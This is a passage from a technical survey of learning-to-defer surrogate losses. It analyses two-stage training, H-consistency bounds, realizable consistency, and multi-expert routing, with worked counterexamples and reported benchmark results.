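However, powers below 1 are still a problem. With $\nu=0.7$ and two correct experts at one half each, the loss is about $-0.23$, which is lower than the zero that the proof assigns to a perfect system. Suppose both experts are right on 90% of inputs. A system that splits its probability equally between them on those inputs has a total loss of about $-0.11$, even if it is wrong on all the others. A perfect system that puts nearly all its probability on one of the two experts has a loss of about zero. If the class contains only these two systems and rescaled versions of them, minimizing the surrogate selects the one that makes mistakes.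 The proof does not address negative losses.

With $\nu=1$ the difficulty disappears, because the loss again becomes the expected deferral loss of a system that chooses at random:

$$1-p_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,p_{K+j}.$$

The argument for one expert also applies to $J$ experts, with $K+J$ options in place of $K+1$. Mao and colleagues proved the corresponding bound, $\Gamma(t)=(K+J)\,t$, and this loss is also realizable consistent. Its drawback, as in joint training with a separate rejector, is the weak gradient of the mean absolute error.

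They tested the loss with two simulated experts, each of whom knew a different 30% of the classes. On photographs of house numbers (SVHN), accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 95.9% for the loss of Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick and 95.8% for their own earlier loss. But the predictor answered only 27% of the inputs, compared with 65% and 79% for the other two. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, all three losses gave about 51% accuracy, but the predictor answered 22% of inputs with the new loss and about 46% with the others. Systems with nearly the same accuracy can therefore send very different numbers of inputs to the experts, which matters if the experts' time is expensive and the deferral cost doesn't include it.

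On synthetic data that a linear system could label perfectly, the new losses with $\nu=0.7$ and $\nu=1$ both came close to 100% accuracy, while the two older losses did not. Each expert was right only on the inputs that the perfect system sent to it. Because no two experts were right on the same input, the test could not reveal the problem with $\nu=0.7$.

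## The two-stage surrogate of 2023 and its proof

Freezing the predictor turns the second stage into a classification problem with $J+1$ options: the predictor and the $J$ experts. In 2023, Mao and colleagues built a family of second-stage losses on this idea and proved an H-consistency bound for the resulting predictor and rejector. They describe their study as the first to explore two-stage training for deferral, although Raghu and colleagues had trained such a system in 2019 without a consistency proof.

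### Building the loss term by term

The rejector computes a score $u_j(x)$ for each expert, and the predictor's score is fixed at $u_0(x)=0$. The option with the highest score answers, so the system defers only if some expert's score is above zero. (Mao and colleagues use the opposite sign and choose the lowest score, which makes no difference.)

As before, let $c_0(x,y)=\mathbf 1[h(x)\ne y]$. Give each option the weight $w_j=1-c_j$, so that the predictor's weight is $w_0=\mathbf 1[h(x)=y]$. Exactly one option answers, so we can rewrite the deferral loss for a frozen $h$ as

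$$\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_j\,\mathbf 1[r(x)=j]=\sum_{j=0}^{J}w_j\,\mathbf 1[r(x)\neq j]+\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_j-J\Big).$$

The system loses the weight of every option it passes over. The last bracket does not depend on the rejector, so training can ignore it. Mao and colleagues then replace each indicator with an ordinary classification loss $\ell(r,x,j)$, which is small when option $j$ scores well above the others:

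$$L_h(r,x,y)=\mathbf 1[h(x)=y]\,\ell(r,x,0)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(1-c_j(x,y)\big)\,\ell(r,x,j).$$

The first term favors keeping the input when the predictor is right and vanishes when it is wrong. Each of the other terms favors deferring to one expert, more weakly the higher that expert's cost. With the logistic loss, the surrogate is

$$L_h=-\mathbf 1[h(x)=y]\,\log q_0-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\log q_j,\qquad q_j=\frac{e^{u_j}}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{J}e^{u_i}},$$

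where $q_0,\dots,q_J$ are the softmax probabilities of the $J+1$ options. The single-stage loss for several experts has the same expert terms, but its first term is $-\log p_y$, which also trains the class scores. Here the only trainable scores are the experts'.

Gradient descent works here even though the indicator in the first term is a step function, which would normally prevent it, because $h$ is frozen and the indicator is a fixed 0 or 1 for each example. In their abstention paper of the same year, Mao and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on this indicator and may fail with a smooth substitute.

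It can fail if we replace the indicator with $p_y$, the probability that the predictor assigns to the true label. Suppose a scan has class probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the predictor estimates them perfectly. The predictor is right half the time, but the average of $p_y$ is $0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38$. An expert who is right 45% of the time would then get the scan, although the predictor is more accurate.

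### One X-ray and two experts

In one example, the predictor labels an X-ray correctly. The general doctor gets it wrong, so $c_1=1$. The specialist gets it right but charges a fee of 0.30, so $c_2=0.30$. The weights are 1 for the predictor, 0 for the general doctor and 0.7 for the specialist.

Suppose the rejector's current scores are $u_1=-1$ and $u_2=1$. The softmax probabilities are then 0.245 for the predictor, 0.090 for the general doctor and 0.665 for the specialist, and the loss is

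$$-\log 0.245-0.7\,\log 0.665\approx 1.41+0.29=1.69.$$

The system sends the scan to the specialist and pays 0.30 for an answer the predictor would have given for free. The slope of the loss with respect to $u_j$ is $q_j$ times the sum of the weights, minus $w_j$. For the specialist this is $0.665\cdot1.7-0.7=0.43$, so gradient descent lowers the specialist's score. If this were the only example, training would bring $u_2$ down to $\log 0.7\approx-0.36$. The predictor would then have the highest score, and the loss would be 1.15.

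Training averages over many examples, so the general case depends on expected weights. At an input $x$, let $\bar w_0$ be the probability that the frozen predictor is right, and let $\bar w_j=1-\mathbb E[c_j(x,Y)\mid X=x]$. The logistic surrogate is smallest when each $q_j$ is proportional to $\bar w_j$, which means

$$u_j(x)=\log\frac{\bar w_j(x)}{\bar w_0(x)}.$$

The highest score therefore belongs to the option with the lowest expected loss. In the first X-ray example from the opening section, the predictor is right with probability 0.50, the general doctor with 0.60 and the specialist with 0.85. The softmax probabilities are 0.26, 0.31 and 0.44, so the specialist gets the scan. With fees of 0.02 for the general doctor and 0.30 for the specialist, they change to 0.31, 0.36 and 0.34, so the general doctor gets it. Both decisions match the Bayes rule.

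With error-based costs, the scores depend only on ratios of accuracies. The specialist's score of 0.53 without fees means that the specialist is right 1.7 times as often as the predictor, but we cannot tell from it how often either is right.

The formula holds for any frozen predictor, including a poor one. On the second, blurred scan, the best label is right with probability 0.50, the general doctor with probability 0.40 and the specialist with probability 0.45, so the best system labels the scan itself. If the frozen predictor instead chooses a label that is right with probability only 0.30, the trained rejector sends the scan to the specialist. That is the best decision for this predictor, although a system with a better predictor would not have needed to defer.

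### The bound

The theorem has two ingredients. The first-stage loss $\ell_1$, such as cross-entropy, must have an H-consistency bound for ordinary classification with some concave function $\Gamma_1$. The second-stage loss $\ell_2$ must have one, with a concave function $\Gamma_2$, for the $(J+1)$-option problem in which one score is fixed. Let $\underline w_j$ and $\overline w_j$ be the lowest and highest values that $1-c_j(x,y)$ can take. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the excess first-stage loss of $h$ over the best predictor in $\mathcal H$, and let $\varepsilon_2$ be the excess second-stage loss of $r$ over the best rejector in $\mathcal R$ for that $h$. The corresponding minimizability gaps are $\mathcal M_{\ell_1}$ and $\mathcal M_{L_h}$. For every pair $(h,r)$ in $\mathcal H\times\mathcal R$ and every distribution, Mao and colleagues then obtain

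$$\mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(h,r)-\mathcal E^*_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(\mathcal H,\mathcal R)+\mathcal M_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}\ \le\ \Gamma_1\big(\varepsilon_1+\mathcal M_{\ell_1}\big)+\Big(1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\overline w_j\Big)\,\Gamma_2\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon_2+\mathcal M_{L_h}}{\sum_{j=1}^{J}\underline w_j}\right).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the predictor. The second measures how well the rejector minimizes the surrogate for that predictor. With the logistic loss in both stages, $\Gamma_1(t)=\Gamma_2(t)=\sqrt{2t}$.

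The proof shows why the excess loss of the predictor and rejector together can be bounded even though the first stage does not use the experts, and how weak that bound can be.

### Splitting the regret

Fix an input $x$ and define three numbers:

- $a$ is the probability that the frozen predictor is wrong at $x$.
- $a^*$ is the lowest such probability for any predictor in $\mathcal H$.
- $b$ is the lowest expected cost of any expert at $x$.

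Suppose the rejector class can choose any of the $J+1$ options at any single input. The best rejector for the frozen predictor then has an expected loss of $\min(a,b)$ at $x$, and the best pair has $\min(a^*,b)$. If the actual pair has an expected loss of $C$ at $x$, its regret there is

$$C-\min(a^*,b)=\underbrace{\big[C-\min(a,b)\big]}_{\text{rejector, given }h}+\underbrace{\big[\min(a,b)-\min(a^*,b)\big]}_{\text{predictor}}.$$

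The predictor's part satisfies

$$\min(a,b)-\min(a^*,b)\le a-a^*.$$

If the best expert is at least as good as the best label ($b\le a^*$), both minima equal $b$ and the difference is zero. If the best expert is no better than the frozen predictor ($b\ge a$), the difference is $a-a^*$. If the best expert is between the two ($a^*<b<a$), the difference is $b-a^*$, which is less than $a-a^*$. The table shows all three cases for a predictor that chooses a label whose probability is 0.30 when the best label has probability 0.50.

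| Scan | Best expert's loss $b$ | Predictor's part of the regret | Limit $a-a^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan, good specialist | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Blurred scan | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Blurred scan, poor experts | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A predictor's mistakes therefore never hurt the system more than they would hurt the predictor alone, and a good expert can make them harmless. The proof relates the first stage to the experts only here, and it assumes the worst case, in which the experts give no help.

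The quantity $a-a^*$ is the regret of ordinary classification at $x$. The bound for $\ell_1$ holds for every distribution, including one concentrated on $x$, so $a-a^*\le\Gamma_1(\text{regret of }\ell_1\text{ at }x)$.

For the rejector's part, let $W$ be the sum of the expected weights $\bar w_0,\dots,\bar w_J$ at $x$. The ratios $p_j=\bar w_j/W$ sum to one, so we can treat them as the probabilities of $J+1$ artificial labels. By the rewriting of the deferral loss above, the rejector's regret is $W$ times the regret of an ordinary classifier on these labels. The surrogate's regret is likewise $W$ times that of $\ell_2$. The bound for $\ell_2$ then gives

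$$C-\min(a,b)\ \le\ W\,\Gamma_2\!\left(\frac{\text{regret of }L_h\text{ at }x}{W}\right).$$

The last step averages over all inputs. Because $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ are concave, the average of each function's values is at most its value at the average. The minimizability gaps appear here because a loss's regret at each input, averaged over all inputs, equals its excess loss plus its gap.

### Why a score fixed at zero needed a new proof

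Earlier H-consistency bounds for the logistic loss required that every option's score could take any real value, but in the second stage the predictor's score is always zero.

The earlier proofs compare a classifier that picks a wrong option with a slightly altered version that does better, obtained by changing the scores of the chosen option and the best option. This fails when one of those options is the predictor, because its score is fixed. Mao and colleagues instead change the two options' softmax probabilities. The predictor's probability, $q_0=1/(1+\sum_i e^{u_i})$, still changes when the experts' scores do. Setting $u_j=\log(q_j/q_0)$ produces any set of positive probabilities, so fixing the predictor's score does not restrict which of these are possible at a single input. The experts' scores must still be free to take any value at that input, as they are in linear models and ordinary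 neural networks.

Suppose option $k$ is best but the rejector picks option $i$, so that $p_k>p_i$ while $q_i\ge q_k$. The altered rejector divides the total $q_i+q_k$ between the two options in proportion to $p_i$ and $p_k$. The smallest possible improvement occurs when $q_i=q_k$, and it equals

$$p_k\log\frac{2p_k}{p_k+p_i}+p_i\log\frac{2p_i}{p_k+p_i}\ \ge\ \frac{(p_k-p_i)^2}{2}.$$

The regret of the logistic loss is at least this large. Solving for $p_k-p_i$, the regret of ordinary classification, gives $\Gamma_2(t)=\sqrt{2t}$.

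We can check this on the first X-ray without fees, where the weights are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85 and $W=1.95$. A rejector that sends the scan to the general doctor instead of the specialist loses 0.25. By the formula, its surrogate regret times $W$ is at least 0.0217. The resulting limit on the deferral regret is $\sqrt{2\cdot1.95\cdot0.0217}\approx0.29$, slightly above the true value of 0.25.

The same method works for other second-stage losses. The exponential loss also has $\Gamma_2(t)=\sqrt{2t}$, and the mean absolute error has the linear $\Gamma_2(t)=(J+1)t$.

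The theorem allows any fixed function as the predictor's score, so it also covers the paper's score-based version, which uses the predictor's highest class score instead of zero. If that score is 4 on the first X-ray, the specialist's score must be 4.53 rather than 0.53. However, a score that changes from input to input may be harder for a rejector from a restricted class to match.

### A denominator that can be zero

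Mao and colleagues say that their bound assumes only that the costs are bounded, but its denominator $\sum_j\underline w_j$ can be zero with the usual error-based costs. Under these costs, $1-c_j$ is zero whenever expert $j$ is wrong, so if each expert is wrong on at least one example, all the $\underline w_j$ are zero.

Mao's thesis confirms that the denominator contains the lower bounds of $1-c_j$. For the predictor-rejector version, the thesis assumes that these lower bounds are positive, which excludes error-based costs with fallible experts. With those costs, the bound as stated is vacuous for the logistic loss, so it cannot establish Bayes-consistency. The mean absolute error avoids the problem because the constants drop out when $\Gamma_2$ is linear.

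Fortunately, the proof supports a better result than the published one. The denominator comes from replacing $W$ with its upper limit outside $\Gamma_2$ and with its lower limit inside. This is unnecessary. For a concave $\Gamma_2$ with $\Gamma_2(0)=0$, the quantity $W\,\Gamma_2(t/W)$ never falls as $W$ grows, so we can use the upper limit in both places. No weight exceeds one, so $W\le J+1$. With the logistic loss in both stages, the bound becomes

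$$\mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(h,r)-\mathcal E^*_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(\mathcal H,\mathcal R)+\mathcal M_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}\ \le\ \sqrt{2\,(\varepsilon_1+\mathcal M_{\ell_1})}+\sqrt{2\,(J+1)\,(\varepsilon_2+\mathcal M_{L_h})}.$$

This version has no troublesome denominator and covers error-based costs.

The new bound is also tighter than the published one where both apply. Suppose there are two experts with a cost of 0 when right and 0.8 when wrong, so that $1-c_j$ lies between 0.2 and 1. If the gaps are zero and $\varepsilon_2=0.01$, the second term is $3\sqrt{2\cdot0.01/0.4}\approx0.67$ in the published bound and $\sqrt{6\cdot0.01}\approx0.24$ in the new one.

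To keep the second term below 0.02, $\varepsilon_2$ must be below 0.0001 with one expert and below about 0.000018 with ten. The same change improves the single-stage bound for several experts from $(J+1)\sqrt{2t}$ to $\sqrt{2(J+1)t}$. The two-stage guarantee therefore worsens no more slowly than the single-stage one as experts are added.

### When the gaps vanish, and when they do not

Every gap in the bound is zero over all measurable functions, so the two-stage procedure is Bayes-consistent for the predictor and rejector together. With enough data and sufficiently flexible functions, it produces a pair as good as any that joint training could find.

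The gaps may not vanish for restricted classes. In their abstention paper, Mao and colleagues remark that they do vanish when the classes include the Bayes predictor and rejector, but for the logistic loss this is not quite enough. The class must be able to produce the true class probabilities as well as the right labels.

Suppose label 1 has probability 0.9 on half of all inputs and 0.6 on the other half, and the predictor must output the same probabilities everywhere. The Bayes classifier always answers 1, and it belongs to the class. The best constant probability is 0.75, with a logistic loss of 0.562. Choosing a separate probability for each half would reduce the loss to 0.499, a gap of 0.063. The first term of the bound is therefore $\sqrt{2\cdot0.063}\approx0.36$, even though freezing the predictor loses nothing, because the first stage has already found the best predictor for every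 possible rejector.

In the two-group example, freezing the predictor does lose something. Label 1 belongs to 40% of inputs, so the best constant probability for it is 0.4, which gives a first-stage loss of

$$-0.6\log0.6-0.4\log0.4\approx0.673.$$

Choosing separately for each group could bring the loss as close to zero as we like, so the minimizability gap is 0.673. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimization in both stages, the first term of the bound is

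$$\sqrt{2\cdot0.673}\approx1.16.$$

The second term is zero because the rejector in this example can treat each group separately. The deferral gap on the left is also zero because the best pair makes no errors. The bound therefore allows an excess deferral loss of 1.16. This is correct, since the true excess is 0.4, but uninformative, since no system with error-based costs can have an excess above 1.

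The proof loses information only when it uses $\Gamma_1$ to convert classification error into logistic loss. Before that step, the predictor's part of the regret is 0 in group A, where the predictor is right, and 1 in group B, where $a=1$, $a^*=0$ and $b=1$. The average over both groups is 0.4, exactly the true excess. The conversion raises this figure to 1.16.

Stopping the proof one step earlier avoids this conversion:

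$$\text{excess deferral loss}\ \le\ \Big[\Pr(h(X)\neq Y)-\mathbb E_X[a^*(X)]\Big]+\sqrt{2\,(J+1)\,(\varepsilon_2+\mathcal M_{L_h})}.$$

If $\mathcal H$ can produce any label at any single input, the bracket is the predictor's excess error over the Bayes classifier. This gives the same limit as the sample-size proof of Charusaie and colleagues, with an added term for an imperfect rejector. It is also better suited to a model that someone else has trained, since we do not need to know which loss they used. The bracket is zero whenever the model chooses the best labels, even if it is overconfident and has a large logistic loss. The drawback is that users have to estimate or guess the Bayes error, which is unknown for real tasks.

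### One expert with a constant cost

The abstention paper contains a simpler version for a single "expert" with a constant cost $c$. As in the earlier section on joint training, let the rejector have one score $s(x)$ and let the system predict when $s(x)>0$. With the exponential function, the second-stage loss is

$$\mathbf 1[h(x)\neq y]\,e^{s(x)}+c\,e^{-s(x)}.$$

This loss replaces the surrogate for the predictor's error in the same paper's joint loss with the actual error. This removes the obstacle to joint training with three or more classes, because the actual error does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For class probabilities of $(0.7,0.3,0)$ and $(0.7,0.15,0.15)$, a predictor that chooses the first class errs with probability 0.3 in both cases. At $c=0.3$ the expected loss is $0.3e^{s}+0.3e^{-s}$, which is smallest at $s=0$, on Chow's boundary.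 The predictor can therefore train with ordinary cross-entropy, which was not possible with the joint loss.

In general the minimum is at $s=\tfrac12\log(c/a)$, where $a$ is again the frozen predictor's probability of error. If $c$ changes, only the rejector needs retraining.

The abstention version weights each option by the cost of choosing the other one, whereas the multi-expert version weights each option by one minus its own cost. Both lead to the same decision, but the minimizing scores differ. Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.9 and the cost of abstaining is $c=0.3$. With a logistic loss, the softmax probability of predicting is then $0.9/1.6\approx0.56$ in the multi-expert version and $0.3/0.4=0.75$ in the abstention version.

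The published bound has the same weakness as before, with $c$ in the denominator. Its second term is $(1+c)\,\Gamma_2(t/c)$, where $t$ is the second stage's excess loss plus its gap. For $c=0.01$ and $\Gamma_2(t)=\sqrt{2t}$, this term is about $14.3\sqrt t$. If we use the upper limit of $W$ in both places, as above, the term becomes $\sqrt{2(1+c)t}\approx1.4\sqrt t$, about a tenth of the published value.

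Mao and colleagues write that with large samples one-stage and two-stage training "converge to the same joint minimizer" of the abstention loss. This holds when the gaps vanish but not for every restricted class. Suppose again that the predictor must give every input the same label. On 90% of inputs the label is 1 with probability 0.6, and on the other 10% it is always 0. Abstaining incurs a loss of 0.3.

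| Predictor | Error on its own | Best rejector | System loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 1 | 0.46 | Abstains everywhere | 0.30 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.54 | Abstains on the uncertain 90% | 0.27 |

The first stage picks label 1 because that label is more accurate overall, and the best rejector for this predictor then abstains on every input. The better system predicts 0 on the inputs where that label is certain. Freezing the predictor adds only a small loss here, but more data would not remove it.

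### The experiments of 2023

Mao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The predictor and rejector were small networks, which they call ResNet-4, and the three experts were larger networks of the same type, ResNet-10, ResNet-16 and ResNet-28. They first trained the predictor with the logistic loss, then trained the rejector with the logistic version of the score-based surrogate, so the experiments did not test the version with a score fixed at zero. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system, averaged over three runs.

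| Data set | Fees | Predictor alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | None | 91.12% | 91.85% | 92.77% | 93.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 70.56% | 72.63% | 75.84% | 77.68% |
| SVHN | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 | 91.12% | 91.66% | 92.05% | 92.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 | 70.56% | 71.73% | 72.31% | 72.42% |

Accuracy rose with each added expert, but each expert was also larger than the last, so the gain could come from having a stronger network available rather than from choosing well among several. The paper does not report the experts' individual accuracies. Without fees, there is no penalty for deferring every image to the best expert, and the table does not show whether the trained rejector did better than that.

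The paper did not compare the method with any other, because Mao and colleagues knew of no established baseline for this setting. A simple baseline would have been to estimate each option's probability of error separately and choose the option with the lowest, as Raghu and colleagues had done with one group of doctors.

Mao's thesis reports single-stage experiments with the same networks and experts, which allows a rough comparison with joint training. Without fees, joint training reached 73.31%, 77.12% and 78.71% on CIFAR-10 with one, two and three experts, between 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points above two-stage training. On SVHN it was ahead by 0.2 to 0.4 points. This direction fits the theory, since ignoring the experts while training the predictor can do considerable harm when the predictor's accuracy is only 70.56%. But the joint system used a different loss function, the generalized cross-entropy,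 which may explain some or all of the difference. In the abstention experiments, two-stage training had performed better.

The results with fees are harder to interpret because accuracy no longer equals one minus the deferral loss, and the paper does not report how often the system deferred. The theorem also does not cover these costs. An expert with a fee of 0.30 has a cost of 1.30 when wrong, which gives it a weight of $-0.30$. With the logistic loss, the term with this weight decreases without bound as the expert's softmax probability goes to zero. If the expert is right less than 30% of the time on some kind of input, the expected surrogate has no minimum for that input.

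Let $C$ be the highest possible cost. If every option, including the predictor, has weight $C-c_j$ instead of $1-c_j$, no weight is negative and the best rejector stays the same. Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 surrogate already measured costs from the highest-cost option in this way.

Choosing data for the second stage is another practical difficulty. The bound uses expected losses on new examples, but a network is usually more accurate on the images it trained on. In the thesis's joint experiments, the experts had trained on the same images as the system that learned to use them. If a frozen predictor has memorized its training images, $\mathbf 1[h(x)=y]$ equals 1 on all of them, and a rejector trained on those images will tend to defer too rarely. Training the rejector on images not used to train the predictor or the experts avoids this bias, but leaves fewer images for the first stage.

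## When a perfect rejector exists, 2023–2025: constant costs, error-based costs and overlapping experts

For a restricted rejector class, the two-stage bound contains a minimizability gap, so it cannot guarantee that training finds a perfect rejector even when the class contains one. Realizable consistency covers this case, but in two-stage training "realizable" can mean either that some pair in $\mathcal H\times\mathcal R$ makes no errors or that some rejector in $\mathcal R$ makes no errors with the predictor already fixed by the first stage.

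With error-based costs, two-stage training can fail even when a perfect predictor-rejector pair exists, whatever the second-stage loss, because the first stage may already have picked the wrong predictor, as in the two-group example. We can only expect a second-stage loss to find a perfect rejector for the frozen predictor, if one exists.

### A positive fee rules out deferral

In 2023, Mao and colleagues proved that two-stage training with the logistic loss in both stages finds a perfect pair whenever one exists. The theorem requires that multiplying any function in $\mathcal H$ or $\mathcal R$ by a number gives another function in the same class. It also requires constant costs, $c_j(x,y)=\beta_j$, so deferring to a given expert has the same cost whether the expert is right or wrong.

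The paper takes these fees to be positive, which makes the theorem much weaker than it sounds. If a system defers a share $p$ of its inputs to expert $j$, it has a loss of at least $p\,\beta_j$. A system with zero loss therefore never defers, and its predictor is right on every input. The first stage is then ordinary classification with a perfect classifier in the class, where the logistic loss was already known to succeed. All that remains for the second stage is to learn not to defer. (With a fee of zero, sending every input to that expert would be perfect by definition, because these costs ignore the expert's mistakes.)

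The last step of the proof also contains an error. With one expert and a predictor that is always right, the second-stage loss is

$$-\log q_0-(1-\beta)\log q_1,$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the softmax probabilities of predicting and deferring. The proof multiplies the scores of a rejector that never defers by larger and larger numbers and concludes that the loss goes to zero. The first term does, but the second grows without limit. With a fee of 0.3 and a deferral score of $-10$, the loss is about 7, far above its minimum of 1.15.

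The theorem's conclusion still holds if the rejector class contains constant functions. The scores $u_j=\log(1-\beta_j)$ minimize the loss at every input and are all negative, so the system never defers. Without constant functions, the conclusion can fail. Suppose the fee is 0.5, 99% of inputs are of type A and 1% are of type B, and the class contains all multiples of two functions. The first function is $-1$ on A and $-100$ on B, and the second is $-1$ on A and $+1$ on B. Positive multiples of the first function never defer, so the class contains a perfect rejector. But the best score is $-0.69$ for both types, and multiples of the second function can come closer to it on average. Their lowest expected loss is 0.96, compared with 1.04 for multiples of the first, so training selects a rejector that defers to an expert on every input of type B.

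Mao repeats the theorem in the 2025 dissertation for systems with only an inference cost. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* acknowledges that the guarantee does not extend to error-based costs, which are the usual choice.

### Three inputs and a straight line

A small example shows how the 2023 logistic loss fails with error-based costs. The input $x$ is a single number with three possible values, there is one expert, and the rejector's score is linear, $u(x)=a+bx$. The system defers when $u(x)>0$.

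| Input | Share | Predictor | Expert | Score of a perfect rejector, $u(x)=x$ | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 2% | Right | Wrong | $-1$ | $-0.95$ |
| $1$ | 1% | Wrong | Right | $1$ | $-0.77$ |
| $10$ | 97% | Right | Right | $10$ | $0.00$ |

The line $u(x)=x$ makes no errors. It keeps the first input for the predictor and defers the second and third to the expert, who is right on both. But the trained rejector keeps the input at 1, where the predictor is wrong, so the system has an error of 1%.

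The expected surrogate loss is

$$0.02\log(1+e^{u(-1)})+0.01\log(1+e^{-u(1)})+0.97\big[\log(1+e^{u(10)})+\log(1+e^{-u(10)})\big].$$

The last bracket is smallest at $u(10)=0$, and its large share holds the line close to zero there. If we set $u(10)=0$ exactly, the other two scores are $u(1)=-9b$ and $u(-1)=-11b$. They have the same sign, so the rejector must treat both inputs alike. Keeping them is better because the input at $-1$ is twice as common. Setting the slope of the loss with respect to $b$ to zero gives

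$$0.22\,\frac{1}{1+e^{11b}}=0.09\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-9b}},$$

and therefore $b\approx0.086$. Letting $u(10)$ vary as well moves it only to about 0.003.

The trained line has an expected surrogate loss of 1.363. Every perfect line has a loss of at least 1.365, and $u(x)=x$ has a loss of 9.71, almost all of it from the input at 10. Both answers are right at that input, so the choice between them does not affect the deferral loss. But the input largely determines the trained line, and more data would not change this.

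The H-consistency bound still holds in this example. The lowest loss attainable at each input separately averages 1.345, so the minimizability gap is 0.018. With the corrected constant from the previous section, the rejector's term in the bound is $\sqrt{4\cdot0.018}\approx0.27$, far above the true excess of 0.01. A more flexible rejector could have a score of zero at 10 and still separate the other two inputs. The failure requires a restricted class and many inputs that both the predictor and the expert get right, which are common when both are accurate.

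### One expert: weighting by the other option's cost

In 2025, Mao and colleagues proposed a repair that treats the frozen predictor as one more expert. In their terms, a predictor with one expert is the "two-expert" case. With $c_0=\mathbf 1[h(x)\neq y]$ as before, the new loss is

$$c_0\,\Phi(u)+c_1\,\Phi(-u),$$

where $\Phi$ is a decreasing function such as the logistic $\Phi(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$. The predictor's cost $c_0$ now pushes the score up toward deferral, and the expert's cost $c_1$ pushes it down. The two-stage abstention loss of 2023 already had this form, with a constant in place of $c_1$.

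The next table compares the two losses under error-based costs. The first number in each cell is the weight in favor of predicting and the second is the weight in favor of deferring.

| Who is right | Loss of 2023 | Loss of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the predictor | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Only the expert | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the three-input example, the new loss is zero at $x=10$ whatever the score is, so only the inputs at $-1$ and $1$ affect the loss, and a straight line can separate them. The rejector $u(x)=x$ has an expected loss of 0.009, and multiplying its score by 10 reduces this to about 0.000001.

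The general proof follows the same two steps as the one for the single-stage replacement loss. It requires $\Phi(t)$ to be at least 1 for $t\le0$, which the logistic function satisfies when divided by $\log2$.

They also proved an H-consistency bound, but its denominator is the sum of the lowest possible costs. This sum is zero with error-based costs, as in the 2023 bound, and the same correction works. For the logistic loss, the excess deferral loss is at most $2\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the excess surrogate loss plus its gap. For the hinge loss, $\Phi(u)=\max\{0,1-u\}$, it is at most $t$. The hinge loss is convex in the score, and its gradient does not shrink on inputs that the rejector gets badly wrong. With a single expert, one loss can therefore have a linear bound, realizable consistency and a useful gradient.

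The last row of the table shows a weakness of the new loss. If both the predictor and the expert are wrong at $x=10$, no rejector can get that input right, but the new loss pulls its score to zero. Training produces the same line as before and sends $x=1$ to the predictor. The 2023 loss gives $x=10$ no weight in this case and separates the other two inputs correctly. Realizable consistency does not rule this out, because no perfect rejector exists when neither answer is right.

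For one expert, we can avoid both problems by subtracting the smaller of $c_0$ and $c_1$ from each. This changes the deferral loss by an amount that doesn't depend on the rejector. With error-based costs, the rejector is then trained only on examples where exactly one of the predictor and the expert is right. The average difference between the weights still equals the difference between the expected costs, so the best score has the correct sign.

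### Several experts: at most one right answer

For two or more experts, Mao and colleagues proposed

$$L=\sum_{j=0}^{J}v_j\,\Psi(q_j),\qquad v_j=1-\sum_{i\neq j}(1-c_i),$$

where $q_0,\dots,q_J$ are the softmax probabilities of the $J+1$ options and $\Psi$ is a decreasing function with $\Psi(1)=0$, such as $-\log t$ or $1-t$. With one expert, $v_j$ is the other option's cost, so the formula agrees with the loss above. With error-based costs, $v_j$ is one minus the number of other options that are right.

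Both of their theorems restrict the costs. The theorem on realizable consistency assumes error-based costs and at most one correct option on any example. The H-consistency bound assumes that $\sum_{i\neq j}c_i\ge J-1$ for every option $j$, which is the same as requiring that no weight $v_j$ is negative. To see what this second condition means for error-based costs, suppose that $m$ of the $J+1$ options are right:

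| Number right | Weight of each right option | Weight of each wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | $-1$ |
| $m\ge3$ | $2-m$ | $1-m$ |

With two or more experts, there are at least three options. If exactly two options are right, at least one is wrong and has weight $-1$. If three or more are right, the right options have negative weights. The second condition therefore also implies that at most one option is right on any example.

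Few real systems satisfy these assumptions, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* calls "natural" in its abstract. If at most one of the predictor and the experts is right on each example, their accuracies add up to at most 100%, so a predictor that is right 92% of the time would leave only 8% of examples on which any expert could be right. In the chest X-ray study described at the start, the accuracies of the model and the two versions of the radiologist added up to 276%.

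Adding fees hardly helps, because weights can still be negative. Suppose the predictor is right and has no fee, an expert is right and has a fee $\beta$, and a third option is wrong. The third option then has weight $1-1-(1-\beta)=\beta-1$, which is negative unless $\beta\ge 1$. With a fee that large, deferring to the expert is never better than a wrong answer from the predictor.

If a perfect rejector exists and at most one option is right on any example, then each example has exactly one right option, $k$. The new logistic loss and the 2023 logistic loss then both equal $-\log q_k$, so the 2025 theorem also proves that the 2023 loss is realizable consistent under the same assumption. For two or more experts, the new logistic loss therefore has no advantage in the realizable case that the theorem covers.

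### What happens when two options are right

Suppose the predictor and the first expert are right and the second expert is wrong. The weights are 0, 0 and $-1$, so the logistic loss is $\log q_2$, which goes to minus infinity as the second expert's probability $q_2$ goes to zero. It is reasonable to lower the probability of a wrong answer, but because the loss on this one example has no lower bound, it can outweigh any number of mistakes on other examples.

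For instance, suppose 90% of inputs are of this kind and only the second expert is right on the other 10%. A rejector that never uses the second expert has an error of 10%. If we lower that expert's score by $s$ everywhere, the loss falls by about $0.9s$ on the first group and rises by about $0.1s$ on the second, so the total falls without limit as $s$ grows. A perfect rejector's loss can also fall without limit, so minimizing the loss does not distinguish between the two rejectors.

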